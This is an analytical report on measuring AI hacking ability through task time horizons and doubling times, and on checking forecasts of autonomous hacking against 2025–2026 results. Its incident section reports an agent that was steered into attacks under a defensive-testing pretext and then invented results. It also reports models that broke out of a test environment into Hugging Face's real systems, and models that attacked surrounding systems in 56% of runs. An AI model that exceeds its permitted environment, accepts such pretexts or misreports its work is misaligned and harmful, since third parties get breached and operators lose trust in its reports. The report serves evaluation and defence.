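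The four-way comparison is less reliable if developers train a new model to use a particular scaffold. The model's score in an older scaffold will then be low partly because the two don't work well together, and testers will credit the new scaffold with skill the model gained in training. Testers can limit the problem by running each model both in its developer's scaffold and in a simple one that stays the same from year to year. UK AISI uses a simple scaffold to measure time horizons, and by spring 2026 the best models were succeeding almost every time on even the longest tasks in its set.

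## Turning success rates into a time horizon and a doubling time

Calculating a growth rate requires a scale that is the same for every test. In 2025 METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do unaided, proposed using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Several groups have since applied this measure to hacking. They estimate that time horizons have doubled roughly every five months for models released since 2024. They agree much less on how long the horizons are, and they have almost no direct measurements for 2023 and 2024.

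### METR's method

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. METR used 170, mostly in software, from picking the right file out of four (a few seconds) to projects that take a person up to 30 hours.
2. Time skilled people on them. METR recorded over 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary average.
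3. Run each model on each task, about eight times, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%. This is the 50% time horizon.
5. Plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line.

The curve in step 4 can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

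where t is the task length in minutes. A higher a means a more capable model. The value of b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling of t takes b off the quantity in the inner brackets. At the 50% horizon that quantity is zero, so log₂ t = a/b. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so there the quantity equals ln 4, or about 1.386.

Take a model with a = 3 and b = 0.6:

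50% horizon = 2^(3/0.6) = 2^5 = 32 minutes

80% horizon = 2^((3 − 1.386)/0.6) ≈ 2^2.69 ≈ 6.5 minutes

This model fails about 14% of four-minute tasks and solves about 14% of tasks that take a person more than four hours, so the horizon isn't a sharp limit.

Now suppose a model released ten months later has a = 4.2 and the same b. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2^7 = 128 minutes. Going from 32 minutes to 128 takes two doublings, so the doubling time is 10/2 = 5 months. With more than two models, the doubling time is one divided by the slope of the line in step 5, if the logarithms are to base 2 and the dates are in months.

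The 80% horizon also doubles twice in this example, from 6.5 minutes to 26, but only because b stayed the same. If the newer model had a = 5.6 and b = 0.8, its 50% horizon would still be 128 minutes, but its 80% horizon would be about 38 minutes, giving an 80% doubling time of 3.9 months. A doubling time should therefore be reported with its success threshold. The threshold made little difference in METR's data, where Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

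The models' 50% horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for models lengthens every horizon without changing the doubling time.

### What a horizon means

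A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or can replace a person for that long. When METR applied the same calculation to the people it had timed, it got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because its bonuses encouraged people to give up quickly on tasks they might not finish.

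Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. A software horizon therefore can't substitute for a hacking horizon.

Real attacks are also messier than most of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the environment changes by itself. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, which is another reason to trust the rate of improvement more than the horizons.

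### Doubling times for hacking

Sean Peters, a software engineer, made the first estimate of time horizons for hacking and funded it himself. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used 552 tasks from five sets, including InterCode-CTF, 50 of the NYU challenges and Cybench. The rest were terminal commands that take an expert between about a second and a few minutes. Each model had one attempt per task, with 15 tool calls on InterCode-CTF and 25 on the harder NYU and Cybench challenges. The best models of mid-2025 reached a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon doubled about every five months.

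The evidence for the early part of that trend is weak. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had doubled every five months, it would have been less than a tenth of a second for GPT-2 in November 2019, the date Peters used. Even the quickest command in the test takes a person longer than that, so the tasks could not measure such a horizon directly. Peters also estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model, and only the Cybench times came from real competitions.

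In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) announced a larger study with Jack Payne to fix these problems. The work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that Peters describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Its study came out in spring 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the study used 291 tasks and added CVE-Bench and CyberGym to the five earlier sets, and ten security professionals calibrated the human times. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time was 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest models were above both trend lines.

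The 9.8-month figure depends heavily on GPT-2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours. That is about 8.6 doublings in seven years, or one every 9.8 months. If GPT-2 had started at two seconds, as it did on METR's tasks, the doubling time to the same endpoint would be 6.7 months. The 5.7-month figure is more useful, because how well a 2019 model completed one-line commands is a poor guide to how fast hacking agents improve.

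UK AISI calculates its horizons at 80% reliability, from self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. It has timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Removing any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and UK AISI could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

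| Series | Models released | Success threshold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, hacking | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, first estimate | up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, second estimate | late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
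| Kwa and colleagues, software | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 6.8 months |

METR also revised its software figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days (5.4 months) to 131 days (4.3 months). The horizon of the top model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Changing the set of tasks can therefore change the estimated doubling time by a fifth, so a one-month difference between two studies of hacking is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

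### Why horizons for 2025 range from six minutes to over an hour

Peters found a horizon of six minutes in June 2025. Lyptus's later work implies a horizon close to an hour for the same month. Going back eight months from its 3.1 hours in February 2026, at its 5.7-month doubling time, gives about 70 minutes, or somewhat less because the newest models were above the trend. UK AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is 16 minutes at 80% reliability. If the 50% horizon is five times as long, as is typical in METR's data, it would be 80 minutes.

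Much of the gap comes from basing the human times on the fastest teams. Peters used first-solve times for Cybench and as a guide when estimating times for the other challenges, and later agreed that this could be a major reason for the short horizons.

AI teams competed against more ordinary players in Palisade Research's two capture-the-flag competitions in 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that AI teams finished in the top 5% of the smaller event, which had about 400 teams, and the top 10% of the larger, which had about 8,000. Using METR's method, Petrov and Volkov found that the agents could solve challenges that take the median participant about an hour.

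A simple model shows how much the result can depend on which humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that human times for a task roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. The model assumes this distribution, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two, and assumes that every team starts the challenge at once. The fastest of 400 teams will typically be about three standard deviations ahead of the median, or about eight times as fast. The fastest of 8,000 will be about 14 times as fast. For the same agent and challenge, a human time of one hour based on the median team would become seven or eight minutes based on the fastest of 400, and just over four minutes based on the fastest of 8,000.

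How long a person takes on a task depends on their familiarity with the material as well as their skill. When METR gave outside contractors some real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects easy and hard tasks differently also changes the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found an example in SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who knew the software. METR used 3.9 minutes as the typical time for repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, but its contractors took an average of 33 minutes on the four such repairs it timed. For repairs estimated at one to four hours,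 the typical time of 120 minutes was close to the measured 132 minutes.

A model that progresses from the short repairs to the long ones has doubled its horizon twice according to the measured times (33 to 132 minutes), but almost five times according to the estimated times (3.9 to 120 minutes). The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

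Lyptus seems to have corrected a similar distortion in Peters's first study. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus results, gives the range of human times for each set:

| Tasks | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short terminal commands (CyBashBench) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
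| NYU challenges | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Lyptus used fewer tasks, which could explain why the Cybench range shrank at both ends. But the longest time in InterCode-CTF rose fourfold, which dropping tasks can't cause. Longer times for easy tasks mean fewer doublings between easy and hard tasks, and so slower measured growth. That helps explain why the doubling time since 2019 was 5 months in Peters's study and 9.8 months in Lyptus's.

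Different budgets account for another part of the gap. Peters stopped an agent after 25 tool calls on Cybench, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. But part of the rise may come from a second attempt, because the summary of the study describes the larger budget as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed.

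The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. The model with a = 3 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes with one attempt. With ten independent attempts, the horizon rises to about 11 hours, because a 6.7% chance on each attempt is enough to succeed at least once half the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. A team in a live contest can usually keep trying until time runs out, so its result is closer to pass@k than to a single attempt.

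Peters's single attempts didn't bias the horizon, but they made it noisier. The small model o4-mini scored slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed to chance. He also suspected that hacking is harder for models than programming, since one wrong step can ruin an attack without producing a useful error message. That may be true, but the later figures of around an hour suggest that his method of measurement caused most of the tenfold gap he saw between hacking and software.

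### When too few long tasks remain

To estimate a 50% horizon, a tester needs some tasks the model usually solves and some it usually fails. By spring 2026 the best models were solving nearly every task. UK AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt with the cap, and the sixth in every attempt once the cap was lifted.

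Solving six tasks out of six is compatible with a true success rate on such tasks as low as 54%, by the exact method used earlier for small samples. The horizon depends enormously on where in that range the true rate lies. If b = 0.6 and the tasks are eight hours long:

| True success rate at eight hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 54% | about 2 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 95% | about 48 hours |
| 99% | about 326 hours |

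A test with six long tasks cannot distinguish a 95% success rate from a 99% one, so the upper end of the estimate is nearly meaningless. This is partly why UK AISI keeps its cap, without which the horizons become impossible to calculate.

METR has had the same trouble with software. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and that METR gives no precise estimates beyond that length. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, and quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

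Time horizons also depend on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would shorten its 50% horizons by 10–15%, and that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

Longer tasks would fix the problem, but people have to attempt them first to establish how long they take. At the $250 an hour that Chauvin assumed for an expert, one attempt at a 16-hour task costs $4,000. METR's contractors often succeeded less than half the time on its longer tasks, so getting three successful timings could take six or more attempts and cost about $24,000 per task. Counting only the successes also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest tend to give up.

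### Trends without human timing

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can rank models without timing anyone. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, using only which models solved which tasks, so a task is rated hard if only the strongest models solve it. METR's method uses a similar curve but sets each task's difficulty in advance from human times. Without those times, the ability scores have no natural unit, and adding a model to the data can change the other models' scores.

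Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built an ability index of this kind for hacking in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The index combines about fifteen tests, including Cybench, CVE-Bench, CyberGym and UK AISI's two ranges. Epoch corrected for tests on which a perfect score is impossible. For example, it treated 65% as the maximum on ExploitGym because that test's makers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code.

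On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. If the index and the time horizon grow together, seven months is 1.5 doublings at UK AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, so Mythos Preview's horizon would be about 2.8 times as long as expected from the trend, or between 1.6 and 6.8 times using Epoch's interval. UK AISI's tasks were too short to test this estimate.

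Most tests in the index give credit for building exploits, so the lead is mainly in that skill. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear, because spending on the search for them rose sharply at the same time.

METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs. Price may therefore be a poor substitute for human time, even though clients pay more for longer jobs.

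### 2023 and 2024 on their own

Neither series that goes back to 2019 includes the original GPT-4. OpenAI had withdrawn it from public use by the time Peters ran his tests, so his trend has no models between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Lyptus's series, as Clark lists it, goes from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and its only other model from that year is GPT-4o, released in May. A trend line across such a gap reflects only the models on either side. UK AISI's 4.7-month trend begins in late 2024.

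METR did test the models of those years on software tasks. The figures below for the first GPT-4 and the April version of GPT-4 Turbo are from McCreary's *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's data. The others are from Kwa and colleagues.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes |
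| GPT-4 Turbo, updated | April 2024 | 6.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 29.0 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 minutes |

The time horizon barely changed in the first 13 months, then grew about sixfold in the next eight. The capture-the-flag results also improved little before the spring of 2024 and clearly improved afterwards.

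The doubling time depends on the dates chosen because progress was so uneven. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew 7.3-fold in just under 21 months, which is 2.9 doublings, or one every 7.2 months. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, it doubled every 3.5 months. Kwa and colleagues fitted lines to their longer tasks and got doubling times of about six months for models from 2023 onwards and about three months for models from 2024 alone. They had only two models from 2023, called the error bars "very wide", and did not consider either figure a sound basis for extrapolation.

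Later data support a faster pace from 2024 on. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up rested on six data points, and argues that the revised task set confirms the speed-up. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the models behind the newer figure came out after 2024, so it can't show how fast progress was during that year.

The US institute's Cybench results give a rough check for hacking itself. GPT-4o solved an average of 8.4 of the 40 challenges per attempt, and o1 solved 13.8. An agent that solved all the challenges with first-solve times up to about 10 minutes, and no others, would match GPT-4o's score. To match o1's, the limit would be about 30 minutes. That threefold rise took just under seven months, which gives a doubling time of a little over four months.

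The estimate is fragile, because a different choice of 40 challenges could easily have changed the number o1 solved by three. If o1 had solved three fewer, its limit would have been about 11 minutes, and there would have been almost no growth to measure. With three more, the limit would have been about 40 minutes and the doubling time 3.4 months.

The best estimate for the whole period therefore has to come from software. Since late 2024, when both can be measured, time horizons in software and hacking have grown at nearly the same rate. UK AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software, using METR's 80% horizons, and estimates 4.7 months for hacking. If the two also grew at the same rate before then, the hacking horizon doubled about every six or seven months between GPT-4 and o1. If the 7.3-fold growth is off by a factor of two, the doubling time could be from 5 to 11 months.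 A doubling time in that range gives two to four doublings between March 2023 and December 2024, most of them after April 2024.

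## Forecasting competent autonomous hacking and checking the forecasts

By mid-2026, AI agents had met the looser definitions of competent autonomous hacking, but nobody has properly tested them against the strictest one. A forecaster therefore has to choose a definition before forecasting a date. Trends measured in 2025 and early 2026 mostly implied dates that were too late, in one case by more than two years.

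### Four targets

"Competent autonomous hacking" could mean any of the following, from easiest to hardest:

- Isolated tasks: the agent reliably solves single problems of professional difficulty, such as finding and exploiting one flaw.
- Weak network: the agent takes over a whole network that has known weaknesses and nobody watching it.
- Hardened network: the agent takes over a network built to good security practice, with no route left open on purpose.
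- Active defenders: the agent takes over a network while capable people or systems try to detect it and shut it out.

"Reliably" also needs a number. An agent that succeeds six times in ten meets a 50% standard but not an 80% one.

AI companies have their own thresholds, which determine the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for hacking, and a model can reach each of them in either of two ways:

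| Level | Through complete attacks | Through software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| Critical | Devises and carries out novel strategies against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" | Develops working zero-day exploits, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |

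For complete attacks, High falls between the weak-network and hardened-network targets. Critical resembles the hardened-network target but also requires a new strategy. Neither definition specifies whether anyone is defending the target. However, OpenAI's February 2026 assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex described a hardened target as one with defences and monitoring that could disrupt the attack. If "hardened" means the same in the definition of Critical, then Critical is close to the active-defenders target.

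The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold "pretty vague" and objected to its emphasis on automation, because AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it replaced them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly argues that a few steps requiring rare expertise, such as developing exploits, hold most attackers back, so a model that does those steps well makes attacks cheaper even if a person directs everything else.

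Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" fit that view better. Irregular says they concern how far attackers could use a model to carry out operations with severe consequences, which doesn't require the model to work alone. Irregular calls Anthropic's thresholds comparable to OpenAI's.

When a company announces that a model has reached a level also depends on how cautious the company is. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, because the model had passed all three of its tests and OpenAI could not rule the level out. The same model completed none of Irregular's multi-step scenarios.

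### From a trend to a date

Predicting the date of competent autonomous hacking from a time-horizon trend requires three doubtful assumptions: that horizons will keep doubling at the measured rate, that test tasks resemble real attacks, and that an agent that reaches a certain horizon could carry out a real attack.

The measured rate has changed over time. UK AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by so much that, in The Decoder's view, it became uncertain whether progress could be forecast reliably. Progress could also slow, for instance if more developers remove hacking material from their training data, as Moonshot did. Assuming a constant rate is still a sensible default, but it only justifies forecasting a range of dates.

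Test tasks are easier than real attacks in some ways and harder in others. On most tests, nobody responds to an alarm, and the agent never has to deceive an employee. OpenAI's framework separately tracks the wider ability needed to handle such situations, which it calls "Long-range Autonomy". But many real organisations are easier to break into than a professional-level challenge, so an agent that fails the hardest tests can still get into a badly run company. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

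Nobody has established what horizon a real attack requires, either. A 40-hour working week is a convenient round number. If someone splits a 40-hour attack into ten parts of four hours, no agent needs a 40-hour horizon. Each part then has to succeed about 93% of the time, though, for the whole attack to have an even chance:

0.93^10 ≈ 0.48

A horizon also measures only one kind of ability. OpenAI reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. An agent might work for 40 hours without finding the exploit it needs.

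### A worked extrapolation

Peters estimated that the best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, so

log₂(2,400/6) = log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 doublings

8.6 × 5 months ≈ 43 months

That gives January 2029. If the true starting horizon was 12 minutes, the date would be one doubling, or five months, earlier. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling. If the doubling time were six months instead of five, the date would be almost nine months later.

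The table repeats the calculation with other measured starting points and rates. It includes a 20-hour task because UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, its weakly defended corporate network. The dates follow from these figures, but the researchers did not publish them as forecasts.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | 20 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
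| Peters: 6 minutes, June 2025 | 5 months | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| Peters: 6 minutes, June 2025 | 8 months | July 2030 | March 2031 |
| Lyptus: 3.1 hours, February 2026 | 9.8 months | April 2028 | February 2029 |
| Lyptus: 3.1 hours, February 2026 | 5.7 months | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| Lyptus, larger budget: 10.5 hours, February 2026 | 5.7 months | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| METR, software: 39 minutes, December 2024 | 7.2 months | November 2027 | June 2028 |
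| METR, software: 39 minutes, December 2024 | 3.5 months | May 2026 | August 2026 |

The 40-hour dates span more than four and a half years. The 20-hour dates can be checked, because UK AISI reported in May 2026 that the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which passes the 50% mark. Peters's own figures gave a date 27 months too late, and Lyptus's figures with a 5.7-month doubling time gave one a year too late. With the larger budget, Lyptus's figures were off by two months.

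Token budgets explain part of that pattern. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, whereas Lyptus allowed two million in its main results and ten million in the larger-budget run. The forecast in the bottom row has the right month, but partly by luck. Its rate comes from a few models released in 2024, which METR considered too short a period to extrapolate from, and its time horizon is for software tasks rather than hacking. The Last Ones is also only one task, and a model could find it unusually easy or hard for its length.

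The required success rate moves the date as well. Take Lyptus's 3.1 hours in February 2026 and the illustrative curve used earlier for time horizons, with b = 0.6. The length of task that a model completes 10% of the time is then

3.1 × 2^(ln 9/0.6) ≈ 3.1 × 12.7 ≈ 39 hours

An attacker who accepts a 10% success rate would therefore have had a 40-hour agent in February 2026. One who needs 50% would have it in November 2027, and one who needs 80% in December 2028. A 10% success rate is poor for attacking one particular company, but it is enough for many criminals, because an agent with that chance against each of 30 similar companies has about a 96% chance of breaking into at least one.

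### How dated forecasts turned out

In his April 2024 account of the GPT-4 experiment, Chauvin wrote that effective and reliable hacking agents were likely by 2026, mostly because the underlying models would be more powerful. This was a bold forecast, since GPT-4 had solved two of seven easy machines. He was right about the date for the weak-network target, and largely right about the cause. By 2026 ordinary coding agents could do work that had once needed a purpose-built scaffold, and replacing the model in them often raised scores substantially. But he didn't define "effective and reliable", so the forecast can't be scored against the two harder targets.

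Chauvin was less accurate about the order of events. He expected competent hacking agents soon after the first agents that could operate a desktop or web browser, because he thought the main difficulty was building any competent agent. Agents instead became good at hacking mainly through the terminal, before they were good at using a desktop, so good desktop agents would have been a late warning sign. METR found that agents' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen remained 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

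The trends that UK AISI measured underestimated later progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Seven months later, the horizon would have been about 29 minutes with an 8-month doubling time, or about 45 minutes with a 4.7-month doubling time. By then Mythos Preview was solving all six of the institute's longest tasks in every attempt, and a cautious reading of that result gives a horizon of about two hours. That is 1.4 doublings beyond 45 minutes, which puts Mythos Preview between six and seven months ahead of the faster trend. Epoch AI used a different method and also put it about seven months ahead of its trend.

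Just before that jump, in March 2026, Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, reported that the best public models had gone in 18 months from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The number of steps they completed had grown nearly sixfold, though none had finished the attack. At that rate, the number would double about every seven months. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview, which was not public, had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. This would have been hard to predict from the number of steps public models had completed.

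In December 2025 OpenAI said it expected coming models to continue on their recent trajectory and was preparing as though each could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Eight weeks later it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The warning was useful, but "could reach" is hard to get wrong. The forecast that models would stay on their trajectory was more specific, and it did less well on capture-the-flag challenges, the measure OpenAI had used to illustrate it. Scores had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November, but in February GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on the professional set. Progress continued on other measures, such as consistency.

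The commentary on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also said that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that threshold. The first Critical designation came only seven months after the first High one.

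Official warnings about attacks are harder to score. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence within months rather than years. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November the head of the NCSC spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. That fits the warning, but attacks overall may not have risen, since some attackers may only have changed their tools.

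Most of the numerical extrapolations gave dates that were too late because their starting horizons were too short, their budgets were too small, or their rates were based on only a few models. All the late forecasts missed the same jump in the spring of 2026, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. They give some reason to expect the next forecast to be too late as well, but not enough to calculate a correction.

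### Attacks on real systems

Anthropic disclosed the first well-documented attack of this kind in November 2025. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, a group that Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state built a framework around a commercial coding agent and got the model to carry out the work by presenting it as defensive testing. The agent scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected login details and sorted stolen data, doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

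That percentage measures how much of the labour the agent did, not how close it came to working alone. People chose the targets and made the decisions at a few important points. They also had to check the agent's reports, because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. If some of the passwords an agent reports are invented, for example, someone has to find out which ones before the attack can continue. The tools were mostly simple and open-source, but the number of attacks the agent could run at once was new. The case shows that agents were useful for large-scale attacks in 2025, but it was not autonomous hacking.

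An incident in July 2026 came closer. OpenAI was testing several of its best models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but they obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached its production systems. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

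Some news reports described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this wording shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. The dispute about intent matters little for measuring skill, because the agents completed a chain of steps, including a zero-day, against a real company without direction. But one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate or predict how the agents would do against a chosen target.

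OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A model that is much better at hacking may therefore cause fewer accidental breaches if it stays within its limits, so the number of breaches is a poor measure of progress in hacking skill.

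Other breaches required less skill. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

Criminals and state-backed groups have since adopted similar agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC's findings from November. Attackers in several sectors were using agent frameworks originally built for authorised security testing, and one was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and their activity was noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly all of it. The attacks are mostly on weak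 networks, and how much people direct them varies.

### Which targets models have reached

Models have reached the isolated-tasks target. By April 2026 the best models had saturated Cybench, and Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of UK AISI's expert tasks. Avoiding detection is an exception, since scores on Irregular's tests of that skill have stayed near 50%. So are the most difficult real products. In Irregular's tests on commercial software and hardware, Irregular reports these success rates:

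| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Human difficulty ratings are evidently a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model, so a forecast that assumes models will progress through the levels in order could easily be wrong.

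Models have also reached the weak-network target at the 50% standard. By July 2026, the strongest closed models were completing The Last Ones in six or seven out of ten attempts. Later models probably exceed 80% on similar networks, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which is much better protected.

Models have only partly reached the hardened-network target. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the agents on Zero Energy received only an objective. This matches the "high level desired goal" in OpenAI's definition. The network had separate sections for company staff, management and research. Its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and its machines had automatic protection. UK AISI considers the result evidence of a rapid advance since April.

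But the network was easier to attack than its description suggests. UK AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The software also lacked any patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router let the agents make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. Zorz adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person's guidance could have improved the agents' results, so the test may also understate what they can do.

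OpenAI's case for Critical relied more on software flaws than on networks. Its experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, the model chained exploits to run commands on the underlying machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. While working on 20 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, it also found and used two zero-days.

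These are serious targets, and the results are strong evidence that Astra can produce exploits that few people could. Whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. The score of zero on Irregular's Elite challenges also weighs against a broad reading of "all severity levels", though Irregular's levels rank challenges by difficulty, not by the harm a flaw can do.

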